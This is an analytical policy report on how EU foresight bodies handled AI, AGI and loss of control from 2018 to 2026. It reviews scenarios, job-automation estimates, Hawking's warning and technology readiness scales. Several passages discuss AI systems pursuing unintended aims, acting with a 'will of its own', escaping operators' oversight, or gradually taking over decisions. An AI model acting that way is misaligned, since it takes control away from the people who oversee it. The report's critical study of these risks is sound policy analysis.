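| Endgame | Economic growth comes before well-being | Automation causes massive job losses, and people work alongside smart robots | 4°C |
| Struggling Synergies | Governments cooperate on the climate and neglect much else | AI raises crop yields; robots and algorithms provide care for the elderly | 1.5°C |
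| Opposing Views | A green alliance competes with one devoted to growth | AI helps the green alliance to reuse materials | 2°C in the text, 2.5°C in the appendix |

Every scenario has a figure for warming, but none has a comparable measure of what AI can do. The climate varies a great deal between scenarios, while AI stays much the same, as a tool for farms, factories and care homes. Endgame goes furthest, with wealthy people enhancing their bodies with sensors and artificial parts, but even there large technology companies, rather than AI itself, dominate public decisions.

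In Struggling Synergies, the JRC describes the latest trend among private companies as "AI-conscious systems" that ensure that firms meet their targets without reducing their profits. The JRC doesn't explain the term. It is probably loose wording for management software, since conscious machines would merit more than a single sentence about company targets.

AGI, loss of control and catastrophic misuse of AI are absent from the four scenarios. One of them, Endgame, includes cyberattacks by rogue states and terrorists on vital infrastructure, but AI plays no part in the attacks. Timing only partly explains these omissions. The first versions date from 2021, before ChatGPT, but the horizon was 2040, and the group was willing to imagine that NATO had disappeared and that two countries had left the EU.

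The omission matters in practice because the JRC recommends testing policies against these scenarios. In a June 2022 test, participants rated six policy options in each of the four scenarios. One option scored positively in all four, and the JRC classed it as robust. That may well be right for these scenarios, but a policy on pensions or schools could pass the same test without anyone having asked how it would fare if machines did most office work better than people.

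Another EU exercise from the same period, *After the new normal*, set out five futures for 2040 after Covid-19 to guide research policy. One of its main themes is control over technological development, meaning the EU's ability to influence technology through regulation, standards and enforcement. This is different from operators' control over a machine, which could be lacking even in an EU with excellent standards.

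### The Commission's annual foresight reports

The Commission has published a Strategic Foresight Report in most years since 2020. The first was about resilience and announced the JRC's reference scenarios. The 2021 report was about open strategic autonomy and drew on the JRC study. The 2022 report covered the green and digital transitions together, and the 2023 report was about sustainability. AI was relevant to all four subjects, but none of the reports was mainly about it.

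The scenarios behind the 2023 report were also limited, because their method required each one to end well and so ruled out catastrophe of any kind. The Joint Research Centre described four versions of the EU in 2050, titled Eco-states, Greening through crisis, Green business boom and Glocal eco-world. Experts developed them in two in-person workshops and further online meetings (Joint Research Centre, 2023). These were normative scenarios, which start from a desirable end and describe how to reach it. The method suits a target such as a sustainable Europe, because it shows officials several ways to achieve it.

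The 2025 report was a clear change. The European Commission (2025) wrote that "many divergent scenarios are plausible" and asked for more proactive preparation for them. The European American Chamber of Commerce in New York (EACCNY) notes that policymakers must now consider unfamiliar and even hard-to-imagine scenarios, and that from 2026 the annual reports will include tests as well as trend analysis.

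The 2025 report gives a prominent place to frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. *The EU's 2025 Strategic Foresight Report*, a summary by the digital-policy project CADE, says the Commission describes frontier AI as advancing faster than any previous technology and bringing new security challenges. The Commission also notes that a few companies and countries dominate the field, and it wants AI to develop safely in Europe. This is much stronger than the language of 2019, but "security challenges" can cover anything from fraud to weapons design, so the phrase alone isn't an assessment of catastrophic misuse.

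The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank which was called ICFG when it reviewed the 2024 ESPAS report, wants the Commission to go further. Its *Submission to the EU's Strategic Foresight Report 2026* lists advanced AI first among the technologies that will bring sharper trade-offs over the coming decade, ahead of biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate intervention.

### Scenarios with AI as a driver

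By 2026, even an environmental study could treat AI as a major factor. *Beyond Competitiveness* (Kimpeler, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) drew five scenarios of Europe in 2040, with funding from the European Environment Agency, an EU body. It placed AI among the factors with both high impact and high uncertainty, alongside global power, security and raw materials, which made it hard to avoid asking how AI might develop differently from one scenario to another.

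In the scenario "AI Takes Over", people hand over tasks to AI one by one, without any machine seizing power. By the late 2030s, governments in many regions have lost much of their authority, and companies, citizens' groups and digital networks do their work. AI coordinates markets, mediates disputes and controls complex systems "with limited human supervision", while the rules meant to keep it in line with public mandates are still in development. Much of this world is fairly pleasant. Citizens' councils and participatory budgets spread, and early warnings from AI reduce the damage from extreme weather.

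Kimpeler and colleagues list misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that people did not intend, among the long-term risks of this world. They propose audit trails, data trusts (bodies that manage data on behalf of the people it concerns) and oversight by citizens. This links loss of control to a policy response, which neither the 2019 ESPAS scenarios nor the JRC's reference scenarios did. The reasoning that connects the two is weak, because Kimpeler and colleagues don't describe how misalignment would arise or why an audit would detect it in a system that few people understand.

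CFG published five scenarios in 2025 as *AI Possible Futures*, with the speed of AI progress as their main driver, and used them in 2026 to test policies. CFG's *AI Preparedness* summarises them as ranging from Plateau, in which a lack of data and reliability slows progress, to Takeoff, in which AI systems fully automate the research that improves them. The three in between differ mainly in who has power over the technology. A few companies dominate in Big AI, the United States and China compete in Arms Race, and governments agree on safety standards in Diplomacy after a serious incident or credible evidence of catastrophic risk. Progress during 2026 has made Plateau look the least likely of the five.

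The Takeoff scenario supplies much of what Gaub's clause lacked. It describes a mechanism, in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, and consequences such as rapid advances in medicine and science. It also identifies a specific danger, that people may struggle to oversee systems they can no longer understand. CFG concludes that Europe would have to build its own capacity before a takeoff began, because it could not do so afterwards.

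The comparison is a little unfair to the JRC. CFG wrote after the release of ChatGPT and only about AI, while the JRC's scenarios had to be useful to officials in every field from fisheries to defence. CFG is also an independent institute that campaigns for more attention to emerging technologies, so it had good reason to put AI at the centre. But the JRC's working group could still have asked in 2021 how capable AI might be by 2040, as one of seven questions.

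None of CFG's five summaries ends in catastrophe, though. Arms Race includes near-miss crises that could push the rivals towards de-escalation, and living conditions improve dramatically in Takeoff. CFG worries about AI, but it may have left out the worst case for the same reason as Gaub, that frightened officials do less. A policymaker who reads only these summaries will see how a disaster might be narrowly avoided but will find no description of one.

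CFG's method of choosing policies shows the same tendency. Its evaluators rated more than forty options for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance across the scenarios, and kept twenty. Six are especially urgent, among them hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, using AI to defend vital infrastructure from cyberattack, and funding research on AI safety and on models that resist misuse. The first on the list is a unified European capital market, which would be useful in almost any future.

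CFG says it preferred robust and feasible measures to those that suit only one scenario. This helps an official who has a limited budget and doesn't know which future is coming. But a precaution that is vital in Takeoff and wasteful in Plateau, such as a costly emergency system for shutting down large data centres, would probably score badly, even though it could be worth having for the same reason as fire insurance.

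## A political strategy note: the EPSC on AI in 2018

*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the EPSC's Strategic Note of 27 March 2018, opens by quoting the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning about the end of humanity, but it doesn't extend a trend or build a scenario to support the warning. A strategy note can leave out such support; it argues for a course of action, usually to a politician with little time. Four weeks later the Commission published an AI strategy that shared many of the note's ideas but mentioned neither Hawking nor any danger to human survival.

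### What a strategic note was for

The Strategic Notes were numbered policy papers. Number 13, for example, by the European Political Strategy Centre (2016), was about the future of work. Juncker and his cabinet were the most important readers, but the EPSC also put the notes online, and others in Brussels used them. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), the strategy of 25 April, cites two of them, the AI note and one that sets out the "innovation principle", a set of tools meant to keep new Commission rules friendly to innovation.

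The EPSC also held a High-Level Policy Hearing in connection with the AI note. *The Age of AI* (2018), a notice that Delft Design for Values posted the day after the note came out, reports that Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist at the institute who works on the ethics of AI, took part. Her presence suggests that the EPSC wanted to hear about ethics as well as economics, but it doesn't show whether anyone at the hearing raised AGI.

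The Commission had started work on AI long before the note, though the strategy followed so soon that the note can look like its first draft. In May 2017 the Commission wrote that Europe should be in a leading position in AI. That October the European Council, where national leaders meet, asked the Commission for "a European approach to artificial intelligence" with a high level of data protection, digital rights and ethical standards. An announcement carried by WiredGov shows that by March 2018 the Commission was recruiting experts on liability and planning to discuss AI at a Brussels conference on 10 April. At that conference 24 member states and Norway agreed to work together on AI.

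A draft of the strategy also leaked before publication. Agence Europe's *No revolution expected for European artificial intelligence strategy* describes the same three parts as the final version: investment, ethics and law, and jobs and skills. Its drafters could still have learned from the EPSC, since both worked for the Commission.

### The argument

PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* summarises the note in a few hundred words. It gives the EPSC's conclusions with hardly any of the evidence, so a point missing from the summary may well be in the full note.

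The EPSC writes that wise use of AI could help with climate change, poverty and disease, while use in bad faith could lead to totalitarianism and war. It describes a "heated race between the United States and China for global dominance" and recommends that Europe respond by deploying AI quickly in business and public administration, supporting first-rate research and developing global rules based on European values.

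The figures on investment and leading companies support the picture of a race. The European Commission put private investment in AI in 2016 at €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, against €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. *The Future of Work?* (Servoz, 2019), a later study by a Commission adviser, named nine companies driving AI worldwide, six American and three Chinese. But Europe had 32 of the 100 most-cited AI research institutions, two more than the United States and more than twice as many as China.

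*Is there an AI cold war?* questioned whether there were only two serious competitors. Its measurements suggest that commentators had exaggerated China's capacity and underrated other regions. But the EPSC's picture has held up well for the most capable systems. As of late 2026, the leading models come from American companies, and the best downloadable models are Chinese.

The EPSC attributed the rapid progress of AI to more computing power, more sophisticated algorithms and much more data. These depend on one another. A learning program adjusts itself until it gives the right answers on a set of examples, such as pictures labelled "plane" or "not a plane". More examples let it find subtler patterns, and more computing power lets it process the examples in a reasonable time. The EPSC concluded that Europe had to act on all three at once.

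In the summary, the EPSC uses these three ingredients only to decide what Europe should invest in. They could also have supported a forecast. If they explained past progress and were all still growing, AI would probably keep improving, and an analyst could then ask how far.

Europe was also short of AI specialists, and the EPSC expected AI to automate many existing jobs. It recommended better safety nets and a shift of the workforce towards "interactive, cognitive and non-routine occupations". This advice assumes that machines will automate routine work first. That assumption was common in 2018 but now looks partly wrong, since the AI systems of 2026 write software and prove theorems, which is highly cognitive and non-routine work.

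Finally, the EPSC wanted "human-centric" AI. It worried that AI would magnify existing inequalities of power as it became part of the infrastructure people depend on. It proposed high and transparent quality standards, continuous monitoring of AI's effects on society, and an updated competition policy. The last was the most practical, because the Commission already had the power to fine companies and block mergers.

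### Privacy as a competitive edge

European law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, which is known as data minimisation. The EPSC conceded that this can look like a disadvantage against China, where personal data flowed more freely. The summary's boldest claim was that, in the long run, digital prosperity would "inevitably" have to go together with citizens' well-being, and that Europe could gain a competitive edge there.

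A country can profit from data for a long time while treating its people badly, so the claim needs a reason why customers or governments would come to reward the stricter approach. In its April strategy, the Commission's reason was trust. It described the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that took effect that May, as a major step towards the trust that people and companies need. Patients who trust a hospital may let it use their scans to train a diagnostic program, which could give the hospital better data than one that never asked. Other countries might also copy the European rules, in which case European companies would already have years of practice in following them.

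Both arguments have the same weakness. The GDPR applies to any company that offers goods or services to people in the EU, so an American firm that complies can earn the same trust there as a European one. Outside the EU, the American firm can still train its systems on data that a European rival could not have collected at home. The rules therefore restrict European companies in their main market without making them more trusted than competitors that comply.

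The Commission seems to have seen part of the problem. It stressed Europe's wealth of industrial, research and public-sector data, much of which is not about individuals, and planned to fund research on AI that needs less data. These were sensible ways to cope with a disadvantage, but they don't show that it was really a strength.

Leading on rules is also different from winning customers. CEPS, a Brussels think tank whose AI task force met throughout 2018, argued that the EU was uniquely placed to lead the world towards responsible AI, but the same report describes Europe as struggling to keep pace with the United States and China.

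Later events give the claim little support. China passed its own law on personal data in 2021, which narrowed the contrast the EPSC had drawn but gave European companies no obvious advantage. Brattberg, Csernatoni and Rugova (2020) were still advising Europe to protect its research base and help its start-ups. It would be unfair to blame the GDPR for Europe's weak position, because the investment gap was already wide in 2016, though Europe had older privacy rules by then.

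The political mood has changed as well. Csernatoni (2025) warned that the EU's turn towards deregulation could make it less credible as a source of global norms. In the foreword to the European Liberal Forum's *Designing Europe's Future* (2025), the politician Svenja Hahn complained that "fear and regulation" had dominated Europe's debates about AI, and called for less red tape. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would make it easier to develop AI with personal data, which suggests that it no longer thought strict privacy rules gave European companies a commercial edge.

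None of this refutes the EPSC, which set no date or measure of success. A fair test would be whether customers choose AI products, or pay more for them, because European law protects their data.

### Hawking's warning

Stephen Hawking had died less than two weeks before the EPSC published its note. The summary begins with his remark that AI "could be the biggest event in the history of our civilisation. Or the worst." In the next paragraph, the EPSC writes that, at worst, AI "used in bad faith" could lead to "a downward spiral of totalitarianism and war", which, according to Hawking, would endanger the survival of humankind.

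The quotation comes from Hawking's talk at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, on 6 November 2017. Ingham's *Stephen Hawking* quotes the talk at length. Hawking saw no real difference between what a brain and a computer can achieve, so he thought computers could in theory match and exceed human intelligence. He then said "success in creating effective AI" could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation, or the worst. The EPSC shortened the quoted phrase to "AI", which makes a remark about a future achievement read like one about the technology of 2018. It also ended the quotation just before Hawking added that humanity might be "ignored by it and sidelined or conceivably destroyed by it".

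Hawking did talk about misuse, including powerful autonomous weapons and "new ways for the few to oppress the many", which are close to the war and totalitarianism the EPSC mentioned. But the destruction he warned of doesn't require a user with bad intentions. He said AI could develop "a will of its own", which might conflict with ours and destroy us. In 2014, he had told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" (UPI, 2017).

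The EPSC therefore presented a warning about loss of control as one about catastrophic misuse. Hawking may also have believed that a war fought with AI could threaten humanity, and any summary has to leave things out. But a reader of the EPSC's summary could conclude that humanity is safe as long as the people who use AI mean well, when Hawking's point about a machine's will was that good intentions might not be enough.

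The longer quotation was already circulating in EU politics. Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister who then led the liberals in the European Parliament, quoted it a month after the talk, including the words "conceivably destroyed by it". In *Why Europe should lead the way on AI and robotics*, he had just described the idea of machines turning on their makers as a "paranoid fantasy". He went on to support a legal status for robots, a voluntary code of conduct for engineers and an EU agency for robotics and AI. The first two would have done little about machines turning on their makers, but an agency with technical staff could at least have studied how that might happen.

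Hawking might not have minded politicians using his words to argue for regulation. He called himself an optimist, and IBTimes UK reports that he urged the EU and other governments to legislate on AI. In the talk, he cited a draft report by members of the European Parliament, which accepted that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades.

The EPSC's recommendations partly address the danger it described. Strict privacy rules make mass surveillance harder, competition policy can limit the power of a few companies, and global norms might restrain military uses if the United States and China accepted them. No recommendation in the summary deals with a machine whose aims conflict with those of its makers. The closest is continuous monitoring, but the EPSC meant monitoring AI's effects on society, which might not be visible until a system was already out of control. The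 "ambitious and rapid deployment strategy" it called for would also have left less time for precautions.

The summary mentions catastrophic misuse but does not explain how AI would bring about a war or a dictatorship. The EPSC's own description of the paper, which Delft Design for Values quotes, is much calmer than the opening. It refers to "likely destabilising effects on some aspects of economic and social life" and says the focus is on sharpening Europe's competitive edge.

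### Three estimates of the jobs at risk

The EPSC returned to work and employment again and again, from the 2016 note to *10 Trends Shaping the Future of Work in Europe*, a report of November 2019 that eolas Magazine's *The future of work* summarises. In 2018 it compared several studies of automation, and Gaub reprinted the comparison in the 2019 ESPAS report. The figures were far apart:

- 47 per cent of jobs in the United States were at risk.
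- 14 per cent of jobs in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were highly automatable.
- Under 5 per cent of occupations were fully automatable.

The estimates differ mainly because the studies counted different things. The 47 per cent comes from Frey and Osborne, two Oxford researchers who in 2013 estimated the risk for whole occupations. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn objected in *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries* (2016) that machines take over single tasks, so this method may exaggerate the number of jobs at risk. The OECD study behind the 14 per cent built on Frey and Osborne's assessment but applied it to individual jobs, using a survey of adults in 32 countries (IZA World of Labor, 2018). It classed a job as highly automatable if the probability of automation was above 70 per cent. The lowest figure matches one published in 2017 by the consultancy McKinsey for occupations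 that machines could take over completely.

All three could be right about the same people. Suppose a town has 100 bookkeepers. Thirty only enter invoices, which software can do, and the other 70 also advise clients, which it can't. If experts rate bookkeeping as automatable, the first method counts all 100 jobs. A study of individual jobs counts 30, and a study of fully automatable occupations counts none, because some bookkeepers do work that software can't.

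The figures also cover different places, since the highest is for the United States and the 14 per cent is an average for many countries. Axios' *A respite from the robots (but a retraining emergency)* (2018) gives the OECD's results for the United States alone, where about 10 per cent of jobs would disappear and another 28 per cent would change so much that workers would need new skills. The estimates for the United States were therefore 47 and 10 per cent, a wider gap than the EPSC's comparison suggests.

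But the OECD found that a further 32 per cent of jobs had a risk of between 50 and 70 per cent. Together with the 14 per cent, that makes 46 per cent, almost the same as Frey and Osborne's figure. A government should use the 46 per cent figure to estimate how many people may need retraining and the 14 per cent figure to budget for unemployment.

All three estimates depend on what experts in the 2010s thought machines could do or would soon be able to do. As long as those limits hold, a varied job protects the person who does it. AGI would remove most of this protection, because it could do the bookkeepers' advising as well as their invoices. The estimates were not designed to cover AGI and could not show how many jobs it would put at risk.

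### "Don't panic"

Juncker asked Servoz, a senior Commission adviser on AI, robotics and the future of labour, for a longer study of the subject, which came out in May 2019. Servoz was based at the EPSC, and SwissCore's *EPSC study* describes the centre as the publisher, although the study presents Servoz's own views. Servoz thought the wide range of the competing estimates, from 14 to 47 per cent, undermined their credibility.

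The study begins with "Don't panic", from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and calls fears of massive job displacement in the longer term "unfounded". Servoz argues mainly from history. Cars replaced horses but created work in factories and on roads. In the United States, banks installed 400,000 cash machines from the 1980s onwards, while the number of bank tellers rose from 500,000 to nearly 600,000.

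The explanation for the increase in tellers doesn't quite fit the figures. Servoz suggests that cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. In urban areas, the average branch needed 35 per cent fewer tellers, but the number of branches rose by 43 per cent. Together, these figures imply about 7 per cent fewer tellers in those areas, so something else must have produced the increase.

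Servoz also reports contrary evidence from the think tank Bruegel, which studied six EU countries and found that one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowered the employment rate by 0.16 to 0.20 percentage points. This was a measured effect, not a prediction, although factory robots are a poor guide to software that can replace office workers. Elsewhere, Servoz writes more cautiously that AI could be much more disruptive than earlier waves of automation and that "no occupation can be considered safe".

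Two scenarios follow from this uncertainty. In a gradual transition, machines propose decisions while people remain responsible and can overrule them. In a substantial disruption, machines prove more accurate and fairer than people, and employers begin to replace workers with them. For example, radiologists would gradually lose their standing if a program always made better diagnoses, while nurses might end up earning more than radiologists because patients still need human contact.

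The disruption scenario matters for control as well as for jobs. A doctor may keep the right to overrule a program but will find it hard to justify doing so once the program is known to be better. People could lose control gradually, as in Kimpeler and colleagues' scenario for 2040. Servoz recognised that workers might lose autonomy and simply follow a machine's instructions, but advised governments to concentrate on the gradual transition because it was more likely, at least in the short term.

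The advice to prepare for the likelier future is reasonable for a labour ministry with a limited budget, but it is weaker as foresight, because governments tend to do this anyway. Servoz's 20 recommendations include as many school hours for computer science as for physics, a personal account to carry social protection from job to job, and an EU board to monitor AI for discrimination, bias and exclusion.

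### What reached the Commission's strategy

| Subject | The EPSC's summary, March 2018 | The Commission's strategy, April 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, algorithms and data | Europe must act on all three | Growth in all three has made AI strategic |
| Data protection | A competitive edge in the long run | A source of trust and a competitive edge |
| Work | New skills and social safety nets | Retraining, more specialists and access to social protection |
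| Global rules | Europe should build them on its values | Europe should promote them in bodies such as the G7 and the United Nations |
| Concentrated power | Competition policy needs updating | Absent |
| War and totalitarianism | Possible results of AI used in bad faith | A passing reference to AI "in the military domain" |
| Human survival | In danger, according to Hawking | Absent |

The overlap is large, but it doesn't show that the strategy took these ideas from the note. The strategy cites the note only once, to support the observation that countries have approached AI in different ways. The European Council had asked for data protection and ethical standards five months before the note appeared, so the strategy would probably have included both anyway.

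The Commission also made commitments that a short political paper could leave to others, especially on funding. It promised about €1.5 billion for AI research and innovation by the end of 2020 and wanted total public and private investment to reach at least €20 billion over the same period. It also planned ethics guidelines and later asked an expert group to write them.

The tone changed just as much. The Commission opens by saying that AI "is not science fiction" and gives everyday examples, such as software that helps Danish emergency services recognise a cardiac arrest from the sound of a caller's voice. It notes that people can use AI, like any tool, for "malicious ends", such as crime and attacks.

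It comes closest to discussing loss of control when it remarks that advanced robots and other connected products "may act in ways that were not envisaged" when they first went into operation. The Commission treated this as a question of product safety and liability, and promised guidance and a report by mid-2019. That would help after an accident with a robot lawnmower, but compensation is of no use after a catastrophe that leaves nobody to pay or claim it.

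The Commission planned to take inspiration for its ethics guidelines from several international efforts, including the Asilomar AI Principles, a list that researchers and others drew up in 2017. The principles call for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks" from AI, and one of them concerns superintelligence. The strategy cites the principles in a footnote but doesn't mention either subject.

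The two documents probably differ partly because they had different purposes. The EPSC could quote a famous physicist to get a politician's attention without having to offer a plan for protecting humanity. The Commission attached actions, deadlines or money to most of the problems it raised. It could reinterpret an existing liability law to cover unpredictable robots, but it had no law or budget for dealing with a machine with a will of its own.

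The Commission complained that many debates about AI rested on "opinions, hearsay and assumptions", and promised to benchmark what AI systems could actually do. Such measurement, which ESPAS's trend reports lacked, could have brought the question back.

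## Scientific reviews and measurements at the Joint Research Centre

In December 2018 the JRC published a broad scientific review of AI and launched AI Watch, a project to monitor the technology for the Commission. The review discusses AGI in two sentences, which add consciousness to the definition and repeat a White House report's forecast that AGI was several decades away. The evidence in that report was much less settled than the forecast. The AI Watch team later set AGI aside as too vague to evaluate, but it measured changes in the generality of AI systems, which neither ESPAS nor the EPSC had tried.

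### What the 2018 review covered

Twenty people wrote the review, *Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective*, with Massimo Craglia as editor. Hundreds of reports on AI were already appearing every year, but Craglia and colleagues argued that most came from industrial or national interests. They wanted to offer an independent European view, with original research and no tie to a single field of policy. The first half compares the United States, China and Europe. The second discusses AI in relation to ethics, law, education, economics, cybersecurity, computing and energy, data, and social resilience.

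The comparison found that the United States, China and Europe each had about a quarter of the world's key players in AI, counting both companies and research bodies. The United States had about three times as many companies as research bodies, China had about six times as many research bodies as companies, and Europe was balanced. Europe produced more than 30 per cent of AI papers in the top journals, just behind the United States at 33 per cent, while China held almost 60 per cent of patents. The team considered China's plan to lead the world by 2030 ambitious but achievable.

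The team recommended that AI in Europe be "human-centred, ethical, secure, and true to our core values", and thought this mattered more than winning a race. It proposed pools of shared public data, computing closer to the sensors that collect the data, and local centres to help small firms and public offices use AI. It also acknowledged that neither theory nor evidence settled how AI would affect employment, and that scientists still knew "very little" about how AI would change the way people think and decide.

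Like the EPSC's note, the technical chapter attributes AI's rapid progress to computing power, algorithms and data. By 2017 the best image-recognition networks included the right category among their top five guesses 97.7 per cent of the time.

Craglia and colleagues were wary of grand predictions. They recalled that early writers on the internet had expected the death of distance and the decline of cities, but cities had kept growing. This is a fair warning, but it covers only the error of predicting effects that do not happen. The early enthusiasts were not much better at foreseeing the internet's real effects, among which Craglia and colleagues listed cyber-threats, misinformation and loss of privacy.

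### Two sentences on general AI

The passage on AGI comes at the end of a section on social robots, which work or live alongside people as colleagues, companions or vehicles. After discussing how these robots might arouse empathy and affect human development, Craglia and colleagues note that all of them are narrow AI. They write, "General AI, which would involve the development of consciousness, is many years away." They then report a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI will not arrive for several decades, and move on to the design and evaluation of algorithms.

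The source cited for the consensus is a 2016 document from the White House's National Science and Technology Council. This was an odd choice for a team that wanted to be independent of industrial and national interests, because the document was a national government's account of what industry thought. It was also two years old. The team itself dated all the major breakthroughs in AI to the previous six or seven years, so the document predated a good part of the boom.

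The review's treatment of AGI rates as "mentioned" on this report's scale. The review gives a date and a citation but doesn't explain why AGI should take decades or what would change that estimate. An official who read the passage in 2018 could have used it for little except as a reason to set the subject aside.

### The White House report behind the forecast

MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes the American officials' statement that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". The JRC's "several decades" turns this minimum into something closer to an estimate. The officials also defined general AI by its behaviour, without reference to consciousness, as a system that appears at least as intelligent as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks.

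They gave two reasons for the long wait. A "broad chasm" seemed to separate narrow AI from general AI, and decades of trying to cross it by extending narrow systems had made little headway. They added in a note that AI researchers had often been too optimistic. In 1957, for example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would outplay people at chess within ten years, but it took forty.

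The same note undermines the consensus, because the expert estimates it reports for the arrival of AGI range from 2030, only 14 years away in 2016, to centuries away. Elsewhere the officials cite a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. The officials had held five public workshops and received 161 written responses, but the note behind the claim contains no poll of private-sector experts.

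Past over-optimism about AI is a good reason to distrust early predicted dates but a weaker reason to trust late ones, because AI had also advanced faster than people expected. On one standard image-recognition test, the best program's error rate fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, compared with about 5 per cent for people. The officials also reported this progress and said that its pace had surprised experts.

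Their policy advice was more useful than their forecast. They thought that fears of superintelligence should have little influence on current policy, since the right steps for the near future were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. But they recommended research on longer-term capabilities and regular monitoring of AI's progress, and asked companies to tell the government when important milestones were close. They had also asked researchers how anyone would recognise that AGI was approaching, and received three kinds of answer:

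- One system handles a wider range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does.
- One method replaces several that used to serve different purposes.
- Researchers solve a specific problem such as transfer learning, in which a program uses what it learned in one task to pick up another quickly.

The report ties AGI to a policy response, which puts it two levels above the JRC's treatment. MIRI, a Californian institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, called the outcome "very promising" because of the recommendation on long-term research. People who worried about AGI could therefore welcome a report that put it decades away, as long as someone monitored progress. The JRC passage repeated the estimate but did not mention monitoring.

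### Why consciousness doesn't belong in the definition

Consciousness usually means subjective experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee or feel pain. General intelligence is an ability, and anyone can test it by setting a wide range of tasks. A creature may have one without the other. A mouse, for example, probably feels pain but lacks general intelligence. A program that filled in tax returns, planned a hospital's operations and taught itself chemistry from a textbook would have a good claim to general intelligence, even if it felt nothing. Any accountants it replaced would lose their jobs whether or not it was conscious.

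Craglia and colleagues included consciousness in their description of general AI as though this were settled, and cited a source that defined the term without it. Their description could be defended on the grounds that general AI might turn out to be conscious. Some scientists think consciousness helps the brain combine information from different senses and memories, and a machine might need something similar to cope with unfamiliar problems. But this is a hypothesis about how general intelligence works, so it needs evidence.

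Their own chapter gives a reason to be careful. Experts used to believe that a computer would have to understand language to translate it, because people do. By 2018, programs that had processed millions of sentences were producing useful translations without any linguistic knowledge. They had not needed the understanding that people need to translate, or at least not the kind experts had expected. Similarly, a machine might not need consciousness to have general intelligence, even if a person does.

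Including consciousness in the definition of AGI is a mistake with practical consequences. Nobody has an agreed test for consciousness in a machine, so an official who waited for a conscious one might never know it had arrived. Many people also find the idea of a conscious computer absurd, so the definition gives them a reason to dismiss AGI that has nothing to do with its risks. Those risks, such as operators being unable to stop a system or a terrorist using it, depend on what the system can do.

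### What researchers expected at the time

Surveys of AI researchers used a definition that avoids the problem. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), respondents in 2016 had to imagine "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They were to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to judge feasibility rather than adoption. This definition is more demanding than the White House's because it includes physical work and cost.

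Taken together, the respondents in 2016 gave such machines a 50 per cent chance of existing within 45 years, or by about 2061. A follow-up survey in 2019 produced almost the same date. "Several decades" was therefore a fair summary of the middle of expert opinion, but it left out the spread. The 2016 respondents also gave a 10 per cent chance within nine years, by 2025, which is too high for something so serious to be treated as a distant possibility.

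The survey answers also depended heavily on wording. When the 2016 questions referred to automating every occupation instead of doing every task, the date for a 50 per cent chance was more than 70 years later, although the two achievements are nearly the same. Such answers can't support a precise date. They are better evidence that the experts were unsure, which the word "consensus" hides.

Both surveys also asked what the long-run effect on humanity would be, on a scale from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". In 2016 the median respondent gave the worst outcome a probability of 5 per cent. Researchers in the field were answering questions about AGI and extinction two years before the JRC's review.

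By late 2026 the JRC's forecast looks far too slow. AI systems prove new theorems and often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Whether this amounts to AGI still depends on the definition.

### Readiness and generality

AI Watch had a wide brief. Its presentation slides described a map of more than 30,000 organisations active in AI between 2009 and 2018, and a collection of 230 uses of AI in European public services. An AI Watch report presented the history of AI as a series of "winters" and "springs", and ended by discussing its uncertain future. These studies recorded who was working on AI and where people used it, but a different tool was needed to show what AI could do.

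*Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) borrowed its scale from NASA, the American space agency. Technology readiness levels describe how far an invention has progressed from idea to everyday use. The Commission had already adapted them for its research funding.

| Levels | Setting | What developers have shown |
|---|---|---|
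| 1 to 4 | Laboratory | Basic principles (1), a concept (2), a proof of concept (3), parts that work together in the lab (4) |
| 5 and 6 | Realistic or simulated conditions | Parts that work there (5), a prototype that works there (6) |
| 7 to 9 | Real use | A prototype in operation (7), a complete and approved system (8), a system proven in practice (9) |

The scale works well for a rocket engine, which has a single function, but it is less informative about AI because the level depends on how much the system is expected to do. In 2020, robots that vacuum floors were at level 9 and already in millions of homes. A robot that could also handle household objects, such as by folding laundry or making a bed, was at level 3, and one that could do most of the housework was at level 1.

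Martínez-Plumed and colleagues therefore drew a chart for each technology, with generality on the horizontal axis and readiness on the vertical. Each step to the right includes everything in the step before and adds more tasks or harder conditions. Most of the curves slope downwards because narrow products reach the market long before general ones. The floor-cleaning robot, for example, had reached the highest level of readiness but had not transformed society. In this scheme, progress towards AI that transforms society means moving the curve towards the top right corner, where a system is both general and ready.

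A steep drop in a curve suggests that the next step needs new fundamental research, while a flatter curve suggests that the basic ideas exist and the remaining obstacles are safety, cost or acceptance. But according to the paper, the shape depends partly on where one draws the steps, since one large step can be split into two small ones.

### Virtual assistants as an example

The chart for virtual assistants, such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, is the closest to today's chatbots. It has three levels of generality.

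| Level of generality | What the assistant does | Readiness in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers preset written questions in one field, such as ticket sales | 9 |
| 2 | Answers spoken questions in many fields and builds its own replies | 7 to 9 |
| 3 | Converses on any topic, models its user and anticipates requests | 1 to 3 |

The first level was easy to score, because companies already used such programs to sell tickets and answer questions about the coronavirus. Products at the second level were on sale, but they fell short of the advertised assistant that could understand people and make decisions for them, so the paper gave a range of scores. The third level required background knowledge, professional conversation on any subject, and a grasp of irony, emotion and meaningful pauses. The paper placed it in early research.

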